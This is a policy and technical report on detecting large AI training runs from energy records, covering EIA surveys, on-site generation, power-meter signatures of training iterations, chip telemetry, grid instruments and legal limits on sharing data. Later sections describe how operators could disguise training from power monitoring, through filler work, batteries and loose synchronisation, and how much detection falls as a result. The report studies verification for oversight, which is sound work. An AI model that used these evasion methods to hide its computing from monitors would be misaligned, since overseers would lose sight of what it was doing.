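The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, already surveys companies that produce, transmit, deliver or sell electricity. EIA (2025) lists ten such surveys, some annual, some monthly and one daily. Because these surveys cover suppliers, a data center's consumption appears only as part of a utility's total sales or a region's total demand. A 100 MW data center accounts for only 0.1% of demand in a region that uses 100 GW.

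Even national figures for data center electricity use are estimates. The Congressional Research Service gives 176 TWh for 2023, a figure from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The International Energy Agency's model puts the same year at about 154 TWh, according to Rigzone's *EIA Launches Pilot Studies to Assess Data Center Energy Demand*. Different definitions may partly explain the 22 TWh gap. It equals about 2.5 GW running all year, or 25 sites of 100 MW each, so a national total is far too imprecise to reveal one training run.

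Company energy reports rarely show how much electricity AI uses. Maksimov cites a 2024 study of 13 major operators in which only Google published the electricity use of its AI hardware. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers separately from the rest of the company.

The EIA is now trying to collect figures directly from data centers. EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot studies on March 25, in Texas, in Washington state, and in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies in these areas and planned to ask each about at least one data center, including its electricity consumption, energy sources, servers and cooling systems. The agency had reason to proceed slowly, because in 2024 it halted a survey of cryptocurrency miners, begun under emergency powers, after two companies sued and called the survey rushed and invasive, as Reuters reports.

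On November 27, 2026, the EIA proposed a permanent annual survey, Form EIA-872. It would cover every US data center designed for at least 1 MW of IT power, and the EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). A campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to be included, 商傳媒 adds. The first survey, in 2027, would collect data for 2026. Comments are open until January 26, 2027.

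The EIA had told two senators in April that it planned a mandatory survey, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey* (2026). In its November notice, the EIA doesn't list the questions or say whether companies must answer. It promises to publish only aggregate figures, and confidentiality law limits how far it can share individual answers with other agencies.

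Maksimov wants Congress to require separate figures for training and inference. The survey would then be the only energy record with direct information about training. An annual figure would still arrive too late to reveal a run in progress, and it would depend on operators reporting honestly. Companies might also differ on whether to count reinforcement learning as training or inference.

Congress has also passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, by 62 votes to 33 in the Senate on November 19 and by 249 to 176 in the House in early December, according to Mintz's *Washington Update* (2026). As of Mintz's December 4 update, President Trump had said he would sign it but had not yet done so. The act would make large data centers pay the full added cost of supplying them. It would also require the EIA to add sites with computational loads to Form 861, the annual survey of electric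 utilities, 商傳媒 reports. Officials could then compare what utilities say they delivered with what data centers say they used.

The European Union has required data center reporting since 2024, as devtake's *The US government is about to make data centers show their power* notes. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power report each year to a European database, including their total electricity use, the electricity used by computing equipment, and their water use. Because computing equipment is reported separately, officials don't have to estimate the overhead. The reports don't separate training from inference.

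The thresholds of these records differ by a factor of almost 100. The table converts each threshold into a number of H100s and the computation those chips could do in 90 days at 40% of peak speed.

| Record | Smallest site covered | H100s at such a site | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM register | 50 MW of demand | 36,000 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| NERC's proposed standards | 50 MW, supplied at 100 kV or more | 36,000 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
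| Proposed Form EIA-872 | 1 MW of IT power | 790 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| EU reports | 0.5 MW of IT power | 390 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

The two annual surveys include much smaller sites, but they can't show when a training run took place. The register and the reliability standards cover fewer sites but are more likely to support timely monitoring.

### Power generated on site

If a site has its own generators, the official can't rely on the utility's meter alone:

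**Site consumption = electricity from the grid + electricity generated on site − electricity sent to the grid**

Suppose a data center uses 100 MW and generates 80 MW of it behind the meter. The utility would record only 20 MW, and an official who relied on that reading would estimate about 14,000 H100s instead of 72,000.

At least 46 data centers with a combined capacity of 56 GW use this approach, according to an analysis by the research firm Cleanview cited in the Institute for Energy Research's *Despite Hype, the Top 10 Data Center States Averaged 14.46¢ Per Kwh*. The total presumably includes a lot of planned capacity, because it is nearly three times the average demand of all US data centers in 2023. The institute, an advocacy group, also reports that Meta has arranged for 813 modular generators at its data center in El Paso, Texas. Some sites will have no connection to the regional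 grid, so they won't appear in an interconnection queue or a utility's readings.

An official reading grid data can also mistake a switch to backup generators for a shutdown. Maksimov describes how voltage fluctuations in Virginia made 60 data centers disconnect from the grid and switch to their own generators. The utility's readings dropped suddenly, but the computers could have kept working.

Fuel records can replace part of the missing information. For a gas-fired plant, the calculation is:

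**Average output = energy in the fuel × generator efficiency ÷ hours**

At 35% efficiency, a plant producing 100 MW for 90 days would burn about 2 billion cubic feet of natural gas, or 23 million a day. The same amount of gas could produce 86 MW at 30% efficiency or 129 MW at 45%, so the official couldn't determine the plant's output from gas consumption alone. Knowing the type of generator, which the air permit usually gives, narrows this range.

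Every day, interstate gas pipelines in the United States post the volumes scheduled at each delivery point. An official could use these figures to follow a data center if its power plant had its own delivery point. The method fails if the plant shares a connection with other customers or buys from a pipeline that stays within one state, as many in Texas do.

Burning that much gas releases about 110,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide, so an official can also use reported emissions to estimate fuel use and then electricity. This check adds little if the operator calculated its emissions from its fuel use. Solar panels and batteries produce no fuel or emissions records.

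Some power records are also improving. The EIA is expanding Forms 860 and 923, its surveys of generator capacity, output and fuel use, to count all new generating units, according to PolicyRisk's *EIA Extends Electric Power Surveys for Another Three Years*. PJM also has a financial reason to ask about on-site power, because its rules let some customers subtract their own generation from their demand. FERC now limits this practice with a 50 MW threshold, but exempts certain plants that also supply industrial heat, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). PJM will therefore often need to know the full demand of the largest sites.

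### What ordinary meter readings can show

Suppose an official has complete readings for a data center that draws a steady 100 MW for 90 days:

**100 MW × 24 hours × 90 days = 216,000 MWh, or 216 GWh**

With about 72,000 H100s, the site could have used this electricity in very different ways.

| Use of the chips | Electricity in 90 days | Each 15-minute reading | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
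| All train one model | 216 GWh | 25 MWh | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Half train, half run inference | 216 GWh | 25 MWh | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| All run inference | 216 GWh | 25 MWh | None |

The electricity readings are the same in all three cases. They put an upper limit on how much training could have taken place, but they are also consistent with no training.

The number of chips is also less certain than the electricity. According to Maksimov, 60–95% of a data center's electricity goes to IT equipment. A 100 MW site could therefore have 60 to 95 MW for computing, enough for about 47,000 to 75,000 H100s. An official who knows the site's PUE can narrow this range considerably.

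More frequent readings help mainly with timing. If the site was idle before and after the 90 days, each type of record would show the following:

| Interval | What the record contains | What an official can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Year | One total of 216 GWh | Average demand of about 25 MW over the year |
| Month | Three bills of 72 GWh each | The months in which the site was busy |
| Hour | 2,160 readings of 100 MWh | The start and end, daily cycles and long interruptions |
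| 15 minutes | 8,640 readings of 25 MWh | Shorter interruptions and how quickly demand rose |

The annual total, which Form EIA-872 and the European reports would provide, is the least useful figure because a small site running at 25 MW all year would produce the same total.

Monthly bills are better than they first appear, because utilities usually charge large customers for their highest demand as well as their total consumption. The two figures give the load factor:

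**Load factor = average demand ÷ peak demand**

A bill for 72 GWh over 30 days means a site drew an average of 100 MW. If the peak was 102 MW, the load factor was 98%, so the site ran almost steadily all month. If the peak was 140 MW, the load factor was 71%, and demand must have varied a lot. An official could use the load factor to find sites with unusually constant demand without asking for more detailed readings.

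Hourly readings can show a daily pattern in a site's power demand. Maksimov notes that inference draws more power when people are using AI services and less when they are not. A site whose demand drops by a fifth every night is therefore probably serving users with at least some of its chips. Steady demand is only weak evidence of training, because an operator can also keep inference chips busy around the clock by serving customers on several continents or giving idle chips other work at night. Cooling equipment uses more electricity on hot afternoons, so even a site that only trains models can have a daily cycle.

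Interruptions are just as ambiguous. If demand falls by half for two hours and then returns, a training run may have failed and restarted, or the operator may have been doing maintenance or testing its generators. The changes in demand that distinguish training are much faster. Maksimov describes demand rising or falling in less than a second as chips switch between tasks. A 15-minute reading averages over hundreds of these changes, so an official would need a meter that takes several readings a second to see them.

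## Telling training from other computing by its power draw

In a large training run, thousands of chips compute and then pause in unison, so the site's power demand can rise and fall about once a second. A fast enough power meter can detect this pattern.

### Why training makes power demand rise and fall

In pretraining, each group of chips usually works on a different part of the training data, but all the groups improve the same model. They repeat a cycle, which engineers call an iteration:

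1. Each group processes its data and calculates how to change the weights to reduce the error. The chips draw close to full power.
2. The groups exchange their results and combine them. Many chips are waiting for data, so they draw less power.
3. Every group updates its copy of the weights, and the next iteration begins.

All the groups have to wait for the slowest one, so they pause at the same time. The same sudden change in power draw therefore reaches the substation and the grid connection, according to *From Barrier to Bridge*, a 2026 paper on planning data centers and power grids together. The paper contrasts this with ordinary industrial loads, which don't change in step within milliseconds.

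The rhythm of these cycles is the iteration cadence. An official can estimate the length of a cycle from the size of the model and the cluster:

**Time per iteration = 6 × weights × word fragments per iteration ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved)**

For a model with 400 billion weights, a training iteration on 16 million word fragments takes about 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would finish it in about one second, while 16,000 H100s would need about six, so "once a second" is only a typical value.

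Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modeled this pattern to study its effect on the grid. They assumed 0.5 to 1.5 iterations per second, with the chips computing for 55–80% of each iteration. In their model, demand drops by 30% on average while the chips exchange results. They took these values from published measurements of chips and servers because no measurements from the newest large data centers were public.

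A single chip's power draw can drop much more. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing the power demand of training, reports that an H100's power can fall by 80% almost instantly when the chip starts exchanging results. The swing at a whole site depends on how much computing continues during the exchange and how closely the chips' pauses coincide, so 30% is only a rough guide.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data center with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Meta planned about 118 MW for the racks that hold them. If all the racks trained one model and their demand fell by 30% each time the chips exchanged data, it would drop from 118 to 83 MW and recover about once a second. A 15-minute reading would miss this 35 MW swing and show only the average, about 107 MW if the chips compute for 70%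 of each cycle.

### Why inference for many users has no shared rhythm

A chatbot's users send requests at different times to many separate copies of its model, and the software adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step. Processing a long prompt draws more power than generating the answer, so each copy's power draw rises and falls. But the copies don't wait for each other, so these fluctuations partly cancel out.

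For *N* similar groups of chips, the difference is roughly:

**Synchronized swing = N × swing of one group**

**Independent swing ≈ √N × swing of one group**

If 100 groups each vary by 0.35 MW, their combined swing is 35 MW when they move together and about 3.5 MW when they move independently. The independent variation is also spread over many frequencies, whereas training concentrates its variation around one.

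Some inference draws power in a regular rhythm, so it could look like training. For example, a company might run a model through millions of prepared questions overnight, with many chips starting each batch together.

### Finding the rhythm in a simulated data center

Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a working data center, so they simulated the readings of a facility-wide power meter using Ko and Zhu's model. In the simulation, one large training run used 90% of the power for AI computing. Four smaller training runs shared 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs (shorter training that adapts an existing model) shared the remaining 5%.

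For comparison, they replaced the large run with inference and kept the eight smaller jobs. The test therefore had to detect a dominant training run at a site that always had some training in the background.

They also let the iteration rate drift, because an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow a real run for anywhere from tens of seconds to hours. A test that looks for a signal at one fixed frequency may miss it after the rate changes.

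Their solution comes from passive sonar and the search for gravitational waves, where a faint signal can also wander in frequency. It works in four steps:

1. Divide a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second (Hz).
3. Divide each strength by the median for that frame and take the natural logarithm. The result is the contrast, which is high if one frequency stands out.
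4. Choose one frequency in every frame so that the total contrast is as high as possible, with a penalty for jumping between frequencies.

The score for the best path through the frames is:

**V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ × Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]**

Here *N* is the number of frames and *kⱼ* is the frequency chosen in frame *j*, numbered from lowest to highest. *L* is the contrast at that frequency, and *λ* is the penalty for moving to the next frequency, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1. The maximum is over all possible paths.

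If the training rhythm were 20 times as strong as the median in every frame, the contrast would be about 3. If the path also moved 12 steps in total, the score would be (36 × 3 − 12) ÷ 36, or about 2.7. A score above roughly 0.91 counts as training. One simulated inference recording scored 0.73, because its best path only connected random fluctuations.

With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the test detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from a single five-minute recording. It detected every run when the typical drift was 0.4 Hz or less, and 96% when it was 1.5 Hz. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% of runs with no drift, but only 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% with a drift of 0.4 Hz.

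Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold using 200 recordings without the large run, so the 1% false-alarm rate depends on just two of them. The true rate for their simulated site could easily be two or three times as high.

Even at exactly 1%, a site that was watched all day would produce about three false alarms, because a day contains 288 five-minute windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the evidence from successive windows:

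**Evidence from one window = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)**

In this formula, *p* is roughly the share of 5,000 comparison recordings that scored at least as high as the new one. The test multiplies the results and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A window that outscores all 5,000 recordings contributes about 35, so two such windows in a row give about 1,250 and trigger an alarm after ten minutes. A typical inference window has a *p* of about 0.5 and contributes 0.7, which lowers the product.

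This method raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without the large run. The calculation assumes that false alarms in different windows are unrelated, but at a real site, one faulty cooling controller could produce a regular signal for weeks.

### What the meter has to record

A meter can miss the rhythm either because it takes too few readings or because it averages each one over too long a period. A reading averaged over one second contains a full cycle of a one-second rhythm, so the high and low phases cancel out. The simulation shows how quickly detection fails:

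| Readings per second | Averaging time | Training runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | Nearly all |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |
| 2 | None | Nearly all |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 0.5 | None | No better than chance |

The meter needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over half a second or less. Two a second is the minimum for a simple meter that doesn't filter out fast changes before recording them. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 to cover the whole frequency range.

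An instrument can easily meet these requirements, but a data center's existing records may not. Ardestani and colleagues report that the power supplies in Meta's racks produce a reading every tenth of a second. The equipment then averages the readings over one second and logs a value only every few seconds. An official who received these logs could not see the cadence in them, even though the sensors were fast enough to capture it.

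### Other loads that look like training

The main weakness of the result is that both the training and the inference are simulated. The simulated training uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the simulated inference themselves, based on how serving software works, and did not check it against recorded power data. They made its fluctuations large so that the test wouldn't be too easy, but large random fluctuations are easier to distinguish from training than regular fluctuations are.

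Tests on a single chip can't settle whether training can be distinguished from other computing by its power draw. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a small model on one Nvidia A100, its power draw varied by only a few watts, out of about 370, in time with the training iterations. Most of the swing in larger training runs comes from pauses while chips wait for each other, which don't occur on a single chip. The researchers plan to measure training on many chips with an external meter.

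They also simulated five loads that imitate the rhythm of training without improving a model. These included an ordinary program that repeats a similar cycle, inference with requests arriving in regular bursts, and a power controller switching up and down. Three detection rules either combined the tracking score with other features or used the shape of the power curve. Each rule classified all five loads as training in at least 97% of recordings.

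The test therefore detects a regular schedule, which is good evidence of training only if the official can rule out other causes. An inspector could record the frequencies of a site's known machinery in advance and ignore signals at those frequencies, as gravitational-wave researchers do. Controllers inside individual chips should affect the signal less at a large site, because thousands of them won't switch in sync.

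The test also searches only for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so it would miss the six-second iterations in the 16,000-chip example above. It could search for longer cycles, but that would require longer frames, which make a drifting cadence harder to follow.

### Measurements closer to the chip

A power reading at the grid connection combines the draw of thousands of chips, the cooling system and the power equipment. Measurements inside the building avoid much of this mixing, and real data are available for them, though so far only from small systems.

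*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic, to distinguish training from inference and other computing. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, with up to eight chips working together. A program that learned from labeled examples was 98.2% accurate, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%.

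The readings came only once a second, which is too slow for the facility test. The program could still recognize training because it also had data on memory and chip activity, which a facility meter doesn't record. Accuracy generally stayed above 90% when the program learned on one type of data center chip and then classified recordings from another.

A cloud provider could collect these readings from its customers' chips without seeing their models or data, and Rahman and Tajdari found no measurable slowdown from collecting them. But if the official distrusts the company that owns the chips, the readings need protection against tampering, because that company controls the software that reports them.

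A separate sensor avoids that dependence on software. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their program separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, including for models that were new to it.

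The clearest sign of training was the update of the model's weights. Moving data in and out of memory limits the speed of this step, so the chip's computing units are less busy and its power briefly falls. The probe can detect this dip even if thousands of chips don't pause together, but someone has to install it inside the server and protect it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator would probably need a continuous presence at the site.

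Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe to check instead whether a chip was doing anything other than the work its operator had declared. The program learned only from recordings of permitted work, in this case inference and idling. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

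At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would still produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. An inspector looking for a frontier run could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips that trigger them together. The check also depends on good reference recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Other errors in the recordings could make the monitor miss training without warning, so the inspector would need to test it regularly on known training runs.

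| Measurement | Where researchers tested it | Main result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power meter | Simulated data center | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected, 1% false-alarm rate | A protected meter on the site's power supply |
| Built-in chip readings | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight chips | 98.2% accuracy | Software on the servers, and tamper protection if the operator isn't trusted |
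| Current probe, comparison with labeled examples | One H200 | 97% accuracy | Physical access to each monitored chip |
| Current probe, comparison with declared work | One H200 | All 188 hidden training periods detected | Physical access and reliable reference recordings |

These percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because accuracy is the share of all workloads identified correctly, while a detection rate is the share of training runs detected. The facility test also involved finding one run in the readings from a shared meter, whereas each probe measured a single chip.

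*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists power meters and similar sensors among six main ways to check compliance. Inspectors could add these sensors to existing data centers, but the sensors still need secure enclosures and a reliable way to predict how much power a declared job should use. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could evade such monitoring until researchers make substantial progress.

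All of these methods become less reliable to some degree when an operator who knows about the monitoring disguises training. In the facility simulation, the most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but a full day of monitoring still detected 87% of the runs. The accuracy of Rahman and Tajdari's method fell to between 43% and 87% in their hardest cases.

Disguising training usually takes extra computing power. Gargiulo and Kulp found that it cut training speed by 28–69%. The most effective disguise in the facility simulation needed 93% more computation to produce an equally good model, so a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would grow to about 5.8 × 10^26. Kimpson and colleagues measured this increase on a very small model, and it could be different for a frontier run.

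### What grid instruments have recorded

Utilities already have some instruments fast enough to detect the rhythm of training iterations. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) measures voltage, current and frequency and records the exact time of each reading. It takes 30 readings a second, according to The Electricity Forum's *Synchrophasor data improving reliability through early risk detection*.

Vanfretti (2026) analyzed power swings that phasor measurement units (PMUs) recorded at a substation supplying a data center on Dominion Energy's grid. The swings became noticeable after a nearby line failed, so they first seemed to come from an unstable grid. Longer records suggested that they came from the data center's own demand, which was repeatedly rising and falling.

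Other recorded oscillations were much faster than the rate at which training iterations repeat. *Grid-Aware Assessment of Forced Oscillations from Spatially Distributed Large Loads* (2026) cites one study of a 14.7 Hz oscillation from a data center and another of 23 Hz oscillations from large electronic loads. Ko and Zhu cite reports that link AI data centers to grid oscillations near 1 Hz, the closest match to training.

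None of these accounts connects an oscillation to a known training run. An official would need the power recording and the operator's job log for the same hours to do that. Such data are rarely public. Participants in a discussion published by NASPI (2026), a US group that works on synchronized grid measurements, said that very few public recordings came from actual data centers.

The instruments can also misrepresent oscillations, mainly the faster ones. Chatterjee (2026), in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, says that AI training can cause oscillations at 0.1–1 Hz and at 5–59 Hz. Thirty readings a second can't properly represent anything above 15 Hz. NASPI's *PMU Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026) warns that even PMUs with higher reporting rates may make these oscillations look much weaker than they are, and recommends adding instruments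 that record the full electrical waveform. A PMU should still be suitable for measuring a cadence near 1 Hz.

A phasor measurement unit (PMU) on a data center's own grid connection measures that site's current, while one farther away picks up the combined effect of many customers and power plants. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) notes that measurements alone can't distinguish an oscillation driven by a load from one that arises in the grid itself.

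The size of a grid oscillation is also a poor guide to the size of a training run. A grid has natural frequencies at which it oscillates easily. In Ko and Zhu's simulations, oscillations became much stronger when the data centers' power draw fluctuated at one of these frequencies. A moderate run could therefore disturb one grid more than a larger run disturbs another.

The recordings are mainly useful to the companies that keep the grid stable. Vanfretti worked with data from Dominion's grid, and NASPI wrote its advice for system operators, who set limits for oscillations and check whether data centers comply. An official trying to detect AI training would have to request the data from the utility or grid operator.

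### How batteries and power smoothing weaken the signal

The repeated power swings that help an official identify training are a problem for the grid. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, they can interfere with equipment at nearby power plants. Data centers therefore have good reason to reduce the swings even if they aren't trying to hide training.

A battery can supply extra power while the chips compute, then recharge while they exchange results, so the grid has to deliver only about the average. Smaller energy stores inside the racks work similarly. With the *EasyRider* design, a rack's demand can fall by 80% at once while the power it draws from the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds. Swings that repeat every second would nearly disappear from the grid's load.

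Software can also smooth demand by giving the chips filler work during their pauses. Ardestani and colleagues report that when Meta tried this on a large training cluster, the power pulses from training disappeared completely and training slowed by less than 3%. Meta's test confirms that a real site can produce the pulses that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, and it shows that an operator can remove them for ordinary engineering reasons with little slowdown.

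Partial smoothing damages the signal less. In the 118 MW example, removing half of a 35 MW swing would leave 17.5 MW, and removing 90% would leave 3.5 MW. Kimpson and colleagues simulated power equipment that suppresses a band of frequencies. Removing half the signal at the center of the band hardly affected their test. Removing 90% or more at 1.0–1.2 Hz reduced detection to between 45% and 63%.

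An official can't treat steady power demand as evidence against training without knowing what smoothing the site uses. Limits on power oscillations would make steady demand more common at training sites, because operators would have to install smoothing to comply.

A meter between the battery and the chips would still record the original swings. A meter on the battery would too, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training iterations. Neither meter would reveal swings hidden by filler work, which keeps the chips' own demand steady. If the energy store is inside the racks, the meter has to be there too, and the official loses the main advantage of measuring at the edge of the site.

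### Reinforcement learning and loosely synchronized training

The facility test works best for pretraining, in which the chips repeat the same short cycle for weeks. In reinforcement learning, some attempts take longer than others, so the chips that generate them finish at different times, and their power demand should look much like that of chips running inference.

Kimpson and colleagues didn't simulate reinforcement learning, so an official has to infer its power pattern from how developers organize the work. Developers can have most chips generate attempts continuously while a smaller group updates the model. If that group used a fifth of the 118 MW, a 30% drop in its demand would be about 7 MW, a fifth of the swing in pretraining. The test might still detect that drop, since in a separate simulation it detected training that used half the power behind the meter, but that is a much larger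 share.

All the chips could also alternate between generating attempts for several minutes and updating the model together. The rhythm of training iterations would then appear in short bursts, and a five-minute recording might contain only part of one. Slower meters could detect the switch between phases, but regular batches of inference might produce the same pattern.

Probes on individual chips may help more, because they can detect a weight update even if the rest of the site is doing something else. But they can't identify chips that only generate attempts for a training run. Only the job log or network traffic would reveal that those chips' output goes back into training.

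Loosely synchronized training is hard to detect for a different reason. Groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange results less often, so their pauses no longer line up. If 16 equal groups ran independently, their combined power swing would be about a quarter of the synchronized one, or 9 MW instead of 35 MW. Kimpson and colleagues simulated one training run without strict synchronization, whose cadence drifted and slipped. They detected it in 47–100% of recordings, depending on the detection rule.

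Training across several campuses doesn't necessarily remove the signal in their power draw. A developer may keep the chips within each campus synchronized but exchange results between campuses only occasionally, because long-distance connections are slower. Each campus's power draw would then have its own rhythm, and an official would need other evidence to show that they were all training the same model.

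### What thermal images can add

A thermal image records the heat from a site's roofs and cooling equipment at one moment. It can help an official tell which buildings on a campus are running, and a series of images can narrow down when a new building started running. Thermal images are most useful at a site with its own generators, where the utility's readings are incomplete.

A thermal image can't show the rhythm of training iterations. Each pause in training lasts a fraction of a second, but the chips, pipes and cooling water hold their heat for much longer, so the heat leaving the building stays almost constant.

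Estimating power from a thermal image is also difficult because weather and the type of cooling affect how warm the equipment looks. A cooling tower carries away much of the heat in water vapor, so it may appear cooler than an air-cooled system that removes just as much. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images in general as a less robust supplement to their six main methods.

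## Who may see and combine the records, and how late they arrive

Many bodies hold the records that could reveal a large training run, and an official can rarely see more than a few of these records. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, local offices have the building files, and the state environmental agency issues air permits for the generators. A utility and the Texas grid operator handle the grid connection, and US customs receives the import entries for the servers. The EIA, the federal energy statistics agency, surveys the companies that supply the electricity.

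These bodies may also record the site under different names. The data center developer Crusoe built the Abilene campus, Oracle rents it, and OpenAI uses the chips. A building permit might name one of Crusoe's subsidiaries, while a customs entry might name the company that assembled the servers. Before an official can combine the records, someone has to establish that they describe the same place.

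No US law appears to require any agency to combine the chip, building and power records of data centers, though some narrower duties exist. The Virginia General Assembly lists an annual state report that combines data centers' contracted electric load, their water use and the permits for their generators. PJM's register of large electricity users collects utilities' records for one region, but neither the register nor the Virginia report covers chips.

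Different definitions would also make the lists hard to merge. PJM counts users of 50 MW or more at a single location, while the EIA's proposed survey starts at 1 MW of IT power. The Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) describes a third threshold, 20 MW, for the electricity customer protections in the September draft of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. A company's data centers at several sites can count together toward that threshold, so one entry might correspond to several in another list.

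### What the law lets agencies share

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps license applications and decisions from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing them is in the national interest. A separate law keeps confidential the declarations that exporters file for each shipment. But within the government, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review license applications, and federal officials must pass on information relevant to enforcing export controls. It is less clear that an official could use these files to look for a lawful training run, because such a run isn't an export violation.

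Outsiders can see some import records because US law makes ship manifests public, though importers can ask customs to withhold their names. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that this access doesn't extend to aircraft manifests. AI servers are valuable enough to travel by air, so the public data probably omits many shipments.

The strictest limits would apply to the EIA's proposed data center survey, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News reports that the EIA plans to publish the results only as totals under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. An agency may use answers collected under this act only for statistics about groups. It can't use an identifiable company's answers for regulation or law enforcement, or give them to another agency for that purpose, unless the company consents. An employee who willfully discloses them faces up to five years in prison.

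An official could therefore learn from Form EIA-872 how much electricity the country's data centers used, but not whether a particular site had doubled its consumption. Making the survey mandatory wouldn't change this. The EIA is preparing security agreements that would give outsiders access to confidential data for "evidence building," but they could still use the data only for statistics.

The EIA has different rules for many of its other electricity surveys. It publishes much of what utilities and power plants report, along with their names, and warns respondents that it may share company-level answers with other federal agencies for official use.

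The new act adds data centers to one of these surveys, Form EIA-861. Libnanews' *Trump signe la réforme énergétique* reports that President Trump signed the act on December 3, although Mintz's update a day later still described it as unsigned. If the EIA keeps its usual terms for the added questions, an official may learn more about a particular site from its utility's answers on Form EIA-861 than from the survey that data centers answer themselves.

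FERC can designate engineering details about the grid as critical electric infrastructure information if they could help someone plan an attack. Federal, state and local bodies then may not release those details under open-records laws, but they can share them with each other under safeguards. State rules and contracts also often restrict what a utility may disclose about a customer, including meter readings, so an official may need the customer's consent, a subpoena or a law written to allow access.

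Access to local permits varies by place. Under the Clean Air Act, a company can't withhold emissions data as a trade secret, which is one reason air permits are so informative about generators. Data on water use is less protected from such claims. In 2021, the city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued to stop *The Oregonian* from obtaining water use figures for Google's data centers, which the city called a trade secret. The city dropped the case in December 2022 and released the figures.

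Developers also ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, and they apply under unfamiliar names. Google used the name Sharka LLC for its data center in Midlothian, Texas. A nondisclosure agreement generally can't override a state's open-records law, but if the file contains only the name of an unknown subsidiary, a records request won't reveal the parent company.

### The 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners

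The EIA already has broad power to demand energy data. Maksimov traces this power to the oil embargo of 1973, when the government had to rely on figures that energy companies supplied voluntarily, and much of the public didn't trust them. Senator Warren's office pointed out in a letter to the EIA that a 1974 law lets the agency require data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption."

In early 2024, the EIA began a compulsory survey of cryptocurrency miners. An agency normally has to publish a planned survey and invite comments before the White House budget office approves it. The EIA got emergency approval instead, arguing that a rising bitcoin price would increase mining while cold weather was straining the grid.

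Riot Platforms, a bitcoin miner, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, sued in February, calling the survey rushed and invasive, Reuters reports. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey. About a week later the EIA settled, agreeing to destroy the answers it had received and to seek public comment before trying again.

The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the EIA could force miners or data centers to answer a properly introduced survey. But the agency lost the data and has moved more slowly since. It told Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter that participation in its data center pilots had to be voluntary under the approval it was using (EIA, 2026). It planned a second round of pilots in at least three more states before developing a mandatory survey. The EIA also used the pilots to ask about on-site generation, one of the largest gaps in utility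 records.

If the EIA holds the first national survey in 2027 as planned, about three years will have passed since the attempt to survey miners.

### When each record appears

A record can exist long before an official outside the organization that holds it can see it. The table gives the approximate times when each record first exists and when such an official can see it.

| Record | When the holder has it | When another official could see it |
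|---|---|---|
| Grid connection request | Usually more than a year before a run, sometimes five to ten | When the utility or grid operator shares it; published queues may give only totals |
| Building and air permit applications | About one to four years before | Within days or weeks if the office posts its files online |
| Export license application | Before shipment, usually months before a run | While other departments review it |
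| Customs entry | About one to three months before the chips are in use | When customs shares it |
| Monthly report on chips sent to five countries | Within about five weeks of the transaction | When the Bureau of Industry and Security shares it |
| Cloud account and chip-hours | From the first day of the run | After a request or subpoena, which can take weeks |
| Power readings several times a second | Within minutes, if the site has a suitable meter | No US agency appears to receive them routinely |
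| Monthly electricity or water bill | About a month after the run starts | With the customer's consent or legal authority |
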